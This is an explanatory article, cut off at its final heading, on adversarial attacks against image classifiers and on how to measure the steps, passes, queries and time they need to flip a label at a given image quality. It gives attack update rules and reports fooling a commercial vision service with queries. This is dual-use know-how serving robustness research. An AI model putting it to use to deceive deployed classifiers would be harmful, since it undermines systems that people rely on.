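# Fooling speed: comparing adversarial attacks on image classifiers by the steps they need at a given image quality

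## What fooling speed is and how an image attack proceeds

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial attack alters the picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier gives it a wrong label. Most attacks work in steps, each shifting the pixel values a little in a direction that makes a wrong label more likely. Fooling speed is how quickly an attack changes the label. Researchers measure it in steps, passes through the model or seconds, but the result means little unless they also measure how much the attack changed the picture.

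In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the image network VGG-19 labels a photograph as a robin with 98.23% confidence. A one-step attack then changes each pixel value by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for people to see, and the network gives the picture a different label.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The network computes from this list one score per class, the logit zᵢ of class i, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

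pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An attacker also needs a single number that measures how badly the classifier does on the image. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives the correct label y. The loss is near zero when p(y) is near one and grows without limit as p(y) falls toward zero. The margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, measures more directly how close the classifier is to an error. The classifier mislabels the image once the margin drops below zero.

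Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. A forward pass through the model produces the logits, and a backward pass produces the gradient.

An attacker must know the network's architecture and weights to compute exact gradients, which is called white-box access. Black-box attackers see only the outputs, or build their images on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, targeted the class that the network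 rated least likely, because ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

### The size of a change

The perturbation δ is the attacked image minus the original. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. L0 is the number of values that differ, L1 the sum of the absolute changes, L2 the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ the largest absolute change. The four can differ greatly for the same perturbation. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 3/255 gives an L∞ of only 0.012, but an L2 of about 4.6, an L1 of about 1,771 and an L0 of 150,528. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, all four norms equal 1.

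A perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change to an image, measured in a stated norm. Given such a budget, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) defines the target of an attack as a valid image that lies within ε of a correctly classified original and whose highest-scoring class is no longer the correct one. The budget must be small enough that the original label still fits the changed image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, leaving no classifier able to recover the original label. Norms match human perception only loosely, so many papers also report image-quality measures such as PSNR or SSIM.

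### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε towards higher loss. This step requires only one forward and one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of such a crude step to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, a sign step of size ε changes the score by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions cancel on average. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten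 digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step with a smaller step size α and computed a fresh gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The Clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of its original and within the valid pixel range. The method is called iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) or the basic iterative method (BIM). For a targeted attack, the target label replaces y and the plus becomes a minus, so that the loss for the target falls. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations (10 for ε = 8), which is enough for a pixel to change by the full ε. They warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

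Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, has nearly the same update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Here Π projects the image onto the nearest point of the allowed region. Under an L∞ budget, this projection is the same as the clipping in I-FGSM, and PGD differs in practice by starting from a random point inside the budget. Under an L2 budget, the attacker usually scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and shrinks the perturbation whenever its L2 norm exceeds ε.

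More steps can find errors that fewer steps miss. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale to attack a network they had hardened on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 PGD steps of size 2 and 45.8% under 20 such steps. FGSM and PGD are still used together as a standard test, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) runs FGSM and 20-step PGD on MNIST. A step count is of little use without the step size, because both limit how far an attack can move a pixel. The PGD steps in *Evasion Attacks* have size 0.01, so 20 of them can move a pixel at most 0.20 from its random starting value, although the largest budget in the experiment is 0.30.

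### One image, step by step

Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes robins from wrens, and its margin for "robin" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values plus a constant. The weights have an average magnitude of 0.001, the original photograph has a margin of 2.00, and no pixel is close to pure black or white. An I-FGSM step of 1/255 then lowers the margin by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59.

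| Step | Margin | Probability of "robin" | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 1/255 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 2/255 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 3/255 |
| 4 | −0.36 | 0.41 | 4/255 |

The label flips at step 4, so the first-flip step is 4. The update doesn't stop the attack there. With a budget of 8/255, the attack can run four more steps, which lower the probability of "robin" to about 6%.

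In a deep network, the gradient changes during the attack and the margin falls by unequal amounts, but the course is similar. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) ran 100 iterations of targeted I-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50 and plotted the average probabilities. The probability of the original class starts high and falls. The pictures pass through a stretch in which no class reaches a probability of 0.9, and most end up in the target class with an average confidence above 0.9, well after the prediction has flipped.

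### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

All three methods above are fixed-budget attacks. They search for the worst error within a given ε, and after the label flips, they can still use the rest of the budget to make the model more confident in the wrong label. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), the standard PGD code in three widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, runs every scheduled iteration because it never checks whether the image already fools the model.

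A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest δ that produces a wrong label. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that this is harder than attacking within a size limit, because a simple projection can enforce a size limit but not a wrong label. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) instead minimises the sum of the perturbation's squared L2 size and a penalty based on the difference between logits. The weight between the two terms has to be searched for separately for each image (the best weights on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵), and the attack often takes thousands of iterations. DeepFool, an older method, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, jumps to where the class boundary would then lie, and repeats until the label changes.

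Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN, keeps searching long after the first flip. At each iteration it takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to a set L2 length. It multiplies that length by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the model, and by 1 + γ if not. Near the boundary the image crosses back and forth, and each pair of crossings multiplies the length by 1 − γ², which is slightly less than one. DDN returns the smallest perturbation that worked, so the image at the first flip may be changed far more than the final result.

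Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of images that the model mislabels within ε, while papers on minimum-norm attacks usually report the mean or median size of the perturbation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), who benchmark more than 100 attack implementations in *AttackBench*, object that these scores do not allow a direct comparison between the two families.

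### What papers count, and who needs the number

Fooling speed has no standard name or unit. Ozbulak and colleagues report the "least number of iterations" that changes the prediction and the computing time in seconds. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the average number of iterations "required to fool the classifier", which ranges from 3.7 to 9.1 depending on the attack and the data. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) fixes the number of iterations and reports the classifier's remaining accuracy, the runtime and the number of changed pixel values.

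Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes instead of iterations, since one iteration can include restarts or an internal search. The time per iteration also varies with the model, even for the same attack. In *JumpReLU* (2019), seven PGD iterations took about four minutes on an undefended network and about five minutes on the defended version. Averages also hide a long tail. *Stop Walking in Circles!* reports that a successful PGD attack typically takes fewer than 10 iterations, but some images need thousands.

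Attack designers use such figures to show progress. Rony and colleagues needed less than 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet pictures with DDN, compared with more than 35 hours with C&W. Speed matters even more to people who train models on attacked images (adversarial training), because they must run the attack again at every training step. Evaluators of defences want to know how many iterations an attack needs before its success rate stops rising. Step counts can also be used for detection. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) counts the gradient steps from an incoming image to a wrong class and rejects the image if the number is large, since natural photographs lie only a few steps away.

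### Why a low count can mislead

A larger step usually flips the label sooner but changes the image more. In the robin example, fooling the classifier takes four steps of 1/255 but only one of 8/255. The single larger step changes the image twice as much, though a change of 3.4/255 would have been enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the general rule that the number of iterations needed is roughly inversely proportional to the step size and proportional to the distortion allowed.

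Kurakin and colleagues tested one-step and iterative attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method halved the accuracy of the network Inception v3 even at the smallest ε. It needed an ε of 128, half the pixel range, to push accuracy close to zero, and by then people could not recognise the pictures either. The iterative methods fooled the network more often at moderate ε and left the content intact, but needed more passes. A ranking by speed alone would therefore put the one-step method first. Step size can also reverse the order among iterative attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues found the sign-based update quickest when all attacks used the same multiplier, and slowest when every step changed the image by the same amount.

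## Recording when each image is misclassified and what it cost

Step size is only one reason why published counts disagree. Two people can run the same attack with the same settings and still report different speeds if one leaves out the images on which the attack never fooled the classifier, or counts only the steps in the last of several restarts. The remedy is to record, for each image, the first-flip step, the computation used up to that step, and the altered image at that step.

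### The procedure

The following loop works for any attack that proceeds in steps, here with a cap of 100.

```
for each test image x with correct label y:
    if label(x) ≠ y:
        leave x out and take the next image
    z ← starting image of the attack
    passes ← 0
    for k = 0, 1, 2, …, 100:
        if k > 0:
            z ← attack_step(z)
            passes ← passes + forward and backward passes in this step
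        q ← z rounded to whole pixel levels (0–255)
        if label(q) ≠ y:
            store k, passes and q
            take the next image
    store "no flip within 100 steps" and passes
```

The opening check removes images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools 40 of those 80, the attack success rate is 50%. Counting the 20 original errors as flips at step 0 would raise it to 60%. Robust accuracy is the share of all 100 images that are still classified correctly under attack, which here is 40%.

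An experiment with several classifiers needs images that all of them label correctly. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images, about 38% of the set, that all seven of its networks classified correctly. This makes the networks comparable, but it favours easily recognised images, which probably take more steps to fool a network with than the average photograph.

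The inner loop starts at zero because the random start of PGD is occasionally enough to change the label.

Checking the label after every step can require extra computation. I-FGSM already computes the current image's logits at the start of the next update, so the experimenter can read the label from them one step late without an extra forward pass. In the robin example, the experimenter learns from the forward pass of step 5 that the image after step 4 is no longer classified as a robin. Checking the rounded image requires a separate forward pass because the attack never runs the network on that image. These separate passes count as part of the measurement rather than the attack, unless the attack uses them to decide when to stop.

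An image that reaches the 100-step cap without being misclassified gets the entry "more than 100 steps", because a later step might have worked. If the success rate is still climbing at step 100, the cap is too low.

Storing the image when it becomes misclassified is useful because the attack may return a different one, and because later steps can reverse the misclassification. DDN, for example, deliberately crosses the class boundary back and forth. The same may happen unintentionally in *TAIGen* (2025), where Roy, Jain and colleagues make attacked images with a diffusion model, a network that builds an image by removing noise over many steps. When they stopped the process early, the success rate against one CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255 rose from 63.55% to 97.47%. They attribute the increase to less build-up of high-frequency noise. The later denoising steps may also have been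 turning images that already fooled the classifier back into ones it classified correctly. Telling the two explanations apart would require a record of every step.

Some black-box attacks start from an image that the classifier already mislabels, so the first misclassification doesn't show how fast they are. The Boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's final label, begins with a very large perturbation and shrinks it while keeping the label wrong. For such attacks, the number to record is the first step at which the label is wrong and the perturbation is within a stated size limit. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) define their problem this way in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, where they aim to bring the L2 norm of the perturbation below a threshold with as few calls to the model as possible. The same rule suits minimum-norm attacks such as DDN.

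### Any wrong label, a target, or a margin

The loop above accepts any wrong label. For a targeted attack the condition becomes label(q) = t, where t is the target, and the count usually rises. An early set of measurements comes from *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, whose attacks do not add a perturbation to the pixels. They alter the inputs of StyleGAN, an image generator, until the picture it produces fools a classifier. StyleGAN has "style" inputs, which control coarse features such as the viewpoint or the furniture in a room, and "noise" inputs, which control fine detail. The experiment counted the updates needed on 1,000 randomly selected images (mean ± standard deviation):

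| Inputs altered | LSUN scenes and objects, targeted | LSUN, untargeted | CelebA-HQ faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 9.1 ± 4.2 | 6.8 ± 3.6 | 7.3 ± 3.0 |
| Noise | 4.5 ± 1.7 | 3.7 ± 1.8 | 6.2 ± 4.1 |

Each target was a wrong class chosen at random. The style attack needed about a third more updates to reach the target than to reach any wrong label, and the noise attack needed about a fifth more. The face classifier had only two classes, so the distinction hardly matters there.

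The table also gives weak evidence that noise attacks are twice as fast as style attacks on targeted images. The step size was 0.005 for style and 0.2 for noise, in units with no common scale, and the paper notes that different step sizes make a fair comparison difficult. Its attacks also stop as soon as the classifier errs. The paper notes that further updates would have produced stronger attacks, so the counts apply to the weakest image that fools the classifier.

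An experimenter who runs a targeted attack can record, without extra computation, both the step at which the classifier stops predicting the correct label and the step at which it starts predicting the target. Two targeted attacks are comparable only if they use the same targets for the same images, since an image of a robin is presumably easier to get misclassified as a wren than as a school bus.

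A stricter definition of a flip requires the wrong class to win by a set amount κ, so the margin must fall below −κ instead of zero. In the robin example, the margin is −0.36 after step 4, −0.95 after step 5 and −1.54 after step 6, so a bare flip takes four steps and a flip with κ = 1 takes six. Images made with a larger κ are more likely to stay misclassified after small alterations, and Ozbulak and colleagues used κ = 20 for the C&W attack in their 2021 study of transfer. But κ is measured in logits, whose size varies between networks, so a κ of 1 can be much harder to reach on one model than on another. A comparison across models might do better to require a minimum probability for the wrong class.

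### Rounding can undo a flip

Attacks compute fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole levels from 0 to 255, so an image that fools the network in memory may stop fooling it once saved. In the robin example, a change of 3.4/255 is just enough to flip the label, with a margin of about −0.01. Rounding reduces each change from 3.4 levels to 3, which brings the margin back up to 0.23, and the network labels the image a robin again.

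*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the C&W attack, treats pixels as continuous during the search and rounds them to whole numbers at the end. Rounding reduces quality slightly, according to the paper, and a search over neighbouring whole-number images restores it where necessary. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes pixels by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects its success. C&W's perturbations are much smaller, and the effect of rounding on them is too large to ignore, so the paper reports success only after rounding.

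Many later attack tools did not take this precaution. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 open-source tools and compared their success rates before and after conversion to whole levels. The rate fell for fourteen tools, and for eight of them it fell by more than 50 percentage points, in one case from 100% to 10%. Adjusting the settings removed the problem only for FGSM, as expected, because a sign step of exactly 8/255 from an ordinary image lands on whole levels. For three others, adjustment reduced the loss but made the attack slower or its changes to the image more visible. No setting helped the remaining ten.

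*DMS* (2024) measured the effect of rounding on individual attacks. The table shows the share of attacked ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 still mislabelled after each type of rounding.

| Attack | To the nearest level | Always down | Always up | In the direction of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.07% | 96.07% | 95.82% | 100% |
| I-FGSM | 86.19% | 90.87% | 89.99% | 100% |
| C&W | 24.59% | 82.00% | 81.37% | 96.32% |

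After rounding to the nearest level, three quarters of the C&W images were no longer misclassified. Always rounding down did much less harm, probably because it enlarges part of the perturbation. It removes small increases but turns a decrease of 0.1 levels into a decrease of one full level, whereas rounding to the nearest level removes both.

The I-FGSM result is harder to explain. *DMS* lists a maximum perturbation of 0.3 for this attack. If that refers to the 0–1 pixel scale, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 76 levels, so a difference of half a level should seldom matter. The C&W loss is more reliable than the exact figure for I-FGSM because it has a clear mechanism and fits the findings of Bu and colleagues.

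The last column shows the remedy that *DMS* proposes. It computes the gradient at the finished image once more, then rounds a fractional value up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the image still doesn't fool the classifier, a second stage estimates which pixels matter most and moves the top 20% by one level, which brings C&W to 97.59%. The first stage takes one forward and one backward pass, like an extra attack step, and the second takes many more. Anyone who uses such a repair should add its passes to the attack's total. The method helped much less in transfer attacks, where it gained about one percentage point on average over the usual ways of rounding.

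The safest check is to save the image, reload it and run it through the classifier's normal preprocessing. *DMS* notes that JPEG, PNG and BMP all store whole numbers, but JPEG also compresses lossily, so a JPEG test mixes the effects of rounding and compression. PNG avoids this problem. TIFF and OpenEXR can store fractional values, but machine learning rarely uses them. Rounding doesn't matter in adversarial training, because the attacked image goes straight from memory into the network. A speed measurement made for that purpose can use the unrounded image if it is labelled as such.

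### Why iterations are not a common unit

One iteration of I-FGSM or PGD takes one forward and one backward pass. Few other attacks are so regular.

Restarts can make the recorded step count too low. Suppose PGD runs for 20 steps from each of several random starting points, fails three times and flips the label at step 5 of the fourth run. The flip took 65 steps in total, but a program that resets its counter at each restart will report 5. Changing the target class can cause the same error. When a targeted attack failed within its 50 iterations, Ozbulak and colleagues chose another target class and tried again, up to five times per image, so an entry of "50 iterations" could mean as many as 250.

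C&W's search for the best weight multiplies the number of iterations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* ran 10,000 iterations at every step of this search, so trying five weights takes 50,000. Most of these iterations were a precaution, since Adam, the optimiser it used, came within 5% of the best value after 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. The number of iterations an experimenter schedules can therefore be far higher than the number the attack needs.

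Black-box attacks depart further from the pattern. The attack by Liu and colleagues, qFool, sees only the classifier's final label and has no gradients. Each of its iterations has three parts:

1. Find a point P on the class boundary. In the first iteration, qFool adds random noise to the image until the label changes, then uses a binary search to move back to the boundary.
2. Estimate the direction in which the boundary faces. The attack adds n small random vectors ηᵢ to P and asks for the label each time. It sets zᵢ to +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The sum Σ zᵢηᵢ, scaled to length one, approximates the direction, because the components that run along the boundary tend to cancel.
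3. Go back to the original image and search along this direction for the nearest point with a wrong label. That point becomes P in the next iteration.

The second part can take thousands of forward passes. Liu and colleagues therefore list gradients, predictions and iterations separately when they compare qFool with other untargeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images. The last column gives the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and attacked images on VGG-19.

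| Attack | Gradients | Predictions | Iterations | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a search for the smallest ε | 1 | about 69 | about 69 | 0.00000128 |
| DeepFool | about 20 | about 20 | about 2 | 0.00000028 |
| C&W | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.00000022 |
| Boundary attack | 0 | about 10,000 | about 500 | 0.00046100 |
| qFool | 0 | about 10,000 | about 3 | 0.00001160 |
| qFool, smooth perturbations only | 0 | about 10,000 | about 3 | 0.00000615 |

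qFool needs nearly as few iterations as DeepFool and less than a twentieth as many as FGSM, but it needs about 500 times as many predictions as DeepFool. An iteration means something different in almost every row. In this version of FGSM, it is one trial of a new ε, without a gradient. In DeepFool, it includes about ten gradients because the method compares the boundaries with several classes. qFool's own iterations also differ in size. It needed two to four iterations per image, and the last iteration used most of the queries.

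The Boundary attack took 500 steps and qFool took 3, but both used 10,000 predictions, so their step counts don't show which does less work. A fair comparison uses the images they produced with those predictions. qFool's MSE was about 40 times smaller than the Boundary attack's, or 75 times smaller when qFool kept to smooth perturbations.

Diffusion attacks use a diffusion network as well as the classifier. According to Roy and colleagues, *TAIGen* needs only 3 to 20 sampling steps, compared with the hundreds typical of such attacks. This count covers only the steps at which the method alters the image, which are 3 out of 50 for CelebA-HQ and 20 out of 100 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The algorithm as printed still runs every denoising step and calls the diffusion network once in each. In each attack step, it calls that network a second time and then runs I momentum updates, a variant of I-FGSM,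 each with a gradient through the classifier. If I were 10, the 20-step attack would require 120 passes through the diffusion network and 200 gradients through the classifier.

The 3 to 20 steps are also a setting, not the number of steps at which each image was first misclassified. In a test on CelebA-HQ with a perturbation budget of 4/255, three attack steps gave a success rate of 77.8% and five gave 99.6%. A single step reached 37.8%, even with twice the budget. These three points on a curve of success against effort are more informative than the statement that the method takes few steps.

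The best basic unit for attacks on one classifier is the pass, as in *AttackBench*. Forward and backward passes belong in separate columns, because adding them requires an assumption about how long each takes relative to the other, which depends on the network and the software. For attacks on an online service, the unit to report is the query, because the owner may charge for queries or limit them. Liu and colleagues used 1,500 queries to change Google Cloud Vision's top label for a picture of a dog and 500 for a picture of a flag.

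### When to use seconds

Time is the better measure when attacks run different networks, because passes through a diffusion model and passes through a small classifier can't be added together. It also includes work outside the model, such as sorting pixels or solving a small optimisation problem at every step, and it reflects parallelism. The queries within one qFool iteration do not depend on each other, so a machine with enough memory can process them together. Each iteration of the Boundary attack depends on the result of the previous one, so the iterations must run in sequence. As a result, qFool can finish much sooner, although both attacks use 10,000 predictions.

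The drawback of measuring in seconds is that the time depends on the machine as well as the attack. Roy and colleagues report 12 seconds for *TAIGen* on ImageNet, or 6.6 with early stopping, and 125.33 seconds for ACA, another diffusion attack. This would make *TAIGen* 10 to 19 times faster. But they ran *TAIGen* on a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor with 32 GB of memory and copied the time for ACA from the paper that introduced it. Differences in hardware, software or settings may explain some of the gap. They probably can't explain all of a tenfold gap, but the size of the advantage will remain uncertain until someone runs both attacks on the same machine.

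A time measurement is usable only if it is reported with the type and number of processors, the batch size, the image size, the numerical precision and the software versions. The batch size matters most. If 100 images take 20 seconds together, the average is 0.2 seconds per image, but a single image run alone may take several seconds because it leaves most of the processor idle. It also matters whether the program removes images from the batch once they flip, because early flips save no time if it doesn't. Graphics processors work in the background, so the timer has to run until they have finished. The first run should not count, since it often includes loading and compiling. Repeating the measurement a few times shows how much it varies.

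Reporting both passes and seconds takes little extra work. Passes can be compared with results from other machines, and seconds include time spent on work that the pass count leaves out.

### From single images to a summary

The experimenter must then summarize the per-image records so that readers can compare attacks, and the choice of summary can reverse the ranking. Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 images for at most 100 steps, and every step takes the same amount of computation. Attack A flips 60 images at step 5 and never flips the other 40. Attack B flips all 100 at step 12.

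| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 5 | 12 |
| Mean with failures counted as 100 steps | 43 | 12 |
| Median over all images | 5 | 12 |
| Success within 10 steps | 60% | 0% |
| Success within 20 steps | 60% | 100% |

The mean over successes makes A look more than twice as fast as B because it leaves out A's 40 failures. An attack could improve this number by failing on every difficult image. Counting each failure as 100 steps raises A's mean to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 43 and puts B ahead, but this mean depends on the cap and would be 403 with a cap of 1,000 steps. The median doesn't depend on the cap as long as more than half of the images flip. A has the lower median here, and would still have it if A failed on 49 images.

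The mean over successes is flawed in a less obvious way, because it compares the attacks on different images. Suppose B averages 12 steps because it needs 4 on each of the 60 images that A can flip and 24 on each of the other 40. B would then be faster than A on every image, but the means over successes would still be 5 for A and 12 for B.

A curve of success against cost avoids these problems. For each cost c, it gives

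S(c) = (images flipped at a cost of c or less) / (all images that the classifier labelled correctly at the start)

Images that are never misclassified stay in the denominator and keep the curve below 100%. In the original example, A's curve jumps to 60% at step 5 and stays there, while B's stays at zero until step 12 and then jumps to 100%. A is therefore the better choice for someone limited to 10 steps and B for someone limited to 12, which no single number would show. Raising the cap on steps extends the curve to the right without changing the earlier part.

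The median is the number of steps at which the curve reaches 50%. The number at which it reaches 90% reflects how many steps the harder images need. If the curve never reaches 90%, the entry should read "more than 100". This is the entry for A, which means that A failed on more than 10% of the images within 100 steps, and the median doesn't show this.

The experimenter also makes a paired comparison, noting for each image which attack flipped it in fewer steps and how many fewer. In the original example, A wins on 60 images, by 7 steps each, and B wins on the 40 that A cannot flip. In the variant with 4 and 24 steps, B wins on all 100. To estimate a range of uncertainty for the difference, the experimenter resamples the images with replacement a few thousand times, keeping the two results for each image together.

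Such a curve would have been useful for the StyleGAN measurements. *Fine-grained Synthesis* used attacked images as training data, but only those that fooled the classifier within 10 updates. The share of images that meet this limit matters for that purpose, and an average such as 9.1 ± 4.2 doesn't determine it.

### The choice of images

Most ImageNet experiments use a sample of the images, often about 1,000, to save computation. Ozbulak and colleagues tested how much the choice of images matters. They first applied uniform noise, Gaussian noise and contrast changes to their 19,025 images, without any attack, changing no pixel by more than 38 of the 255 levels. At least one of the seven networks changed its label for 9,615 images, about half. They called these images fragile and the other 9,410 hard.

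Of all the images PGD produced against ResNet-50, 32% also fooled VGG-16. The rate was 51% for fragile images and 15% for hard ones, so the same attack could appear three times as effective when tested on fragile images as on hard ones.

They then drew 1,000 images at random, 10,000 times. Between the highest and lowest draws, transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, the average L2 perturbation by up to 1.01, and the average L∞ perturbation by up to 0.03, or about 8/255. These gaps are large for the field, where 8/255 is often the entire budget, but they are between the most extreme of 10,000 draws. For a success rate near 50%, ordinary sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 12 points between such extremes, and only about 2 points between two typical draws. A random sample of 1,000 images is therefore more reliable than the 12.5-point gap suggests. With 100 images,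 two typical draws would differ by about 6 points, and a sample that isn't random can be off by much more.

The study measured transfer and perturbation size, not step counts, but these should depend on the images in a similar way. The robin photograph, with a starting margin of 2.00, needs four steps, while an image starting at 0.50 would need only one. Similarly, Ozbulak and colleagues found that images needed less perturbation when the network's second most likely class was nearly as probable as its first. The correlation between the ratio of these two probabilities and the L2 perturbation was −0.64 for PGD.

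The ratio can also be used to filter images, since it requires only one forward pass per image. Removing the images with the highest and lowest ratios reduced the spread between draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points for transfer, from 1.01 to 0.71 for L2 and from 0.03 to 0.01 for L∞. However, the filter identified fragile images better than hard ones, and the filtered results no longer describe the full range of images. Running every attack on the same random sample is simpler. If the sample has many fragile images, all the attacks speed up, and much of the effect cancels in the paired differences. The absolute step counts still depend on the sample, so a paper that reports them should publish the list of images along with the first-flip records.

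## Measuring how much the attack changed the image

The first-flip record includes the attacked image, so the experimenter can compare it with the original later without repeating the attack. The norm that limits an attack measures how far the pixel values moved, but people can overlook a large change and notice a small one. Guo and colleagues list PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID as other scores that researchers use to judge whether a change is visible.

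### Mean squared error and PSNR

The mean squared error is the average squared change over all n pixel values:

MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares this error with the largest possible pixel value M, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is 255 or 1, depending on the pixel scale. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If an attack moves every pixel value by 8/255, the MSE is 64 on the 0–255 scale and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025/64), or about 30.1 dB. A change of 1/255 gives about 48.1 dB. Halving a perturbation raises the PSNR by about 6 dB.

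The MSE is the squared L2 norm divided by n, so for images of the same size, PSNR ranks perturbations in the same order as L2. An L∞ budget of ε also sets a minimum PSNR, reached when every value in the image moves by the full ε. The minimum is 30.1 dB for ε = 8/255 and about 24.0 dB for ε = 16/255.

L2 and PSNR measure how much each pixel changes, but not the pattern those changes form. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, note that they don't match human vision on blurring and spatial transformations. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values, although it looks the same.

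### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows, often 11 by 11 pixels. For each window it computes

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] · [(2c + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean brightness of the window in the original and attacked image, σ² and σ′² are the variances, and c is the covariance between the two versions of the window. The constants C₁ = (0.01M)² and C₂ = (0.03M)² keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

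Three changes that each move every pixel by 8/255 have the same PSNR, 30.1 dB, but differ in SSIM. The SSIM values are for a window of medium brightness (μ = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale), and the textured window has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Change | Brightness factor | Pattern factor | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 8/255 brighter | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Random ±8/255 in a textured window | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
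| Random ±8/255 in a perfectly flat window | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

This fits everyday experience, since grain is much easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) finds that SSIM works well for automatically detecting low-quality attacked images, such as those in which an attack destroyed the whole picture. The paper also builds attacks that optimise SSIM. These attacks score well on SSIM by design, so a fair test of their image quality needs a different measure.

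SSIM can fall sharply when the contents of an image move slightly, and it can stay high when the meaning changes. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows a picture of a horse whose SSIM fell to 0.36 after a slight geometric transformation, although the two versions look alike. A portrait scored 0.95 with the face replaced by another person's, but only 0.87 with uniform noise added.

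### LPIPS and FID

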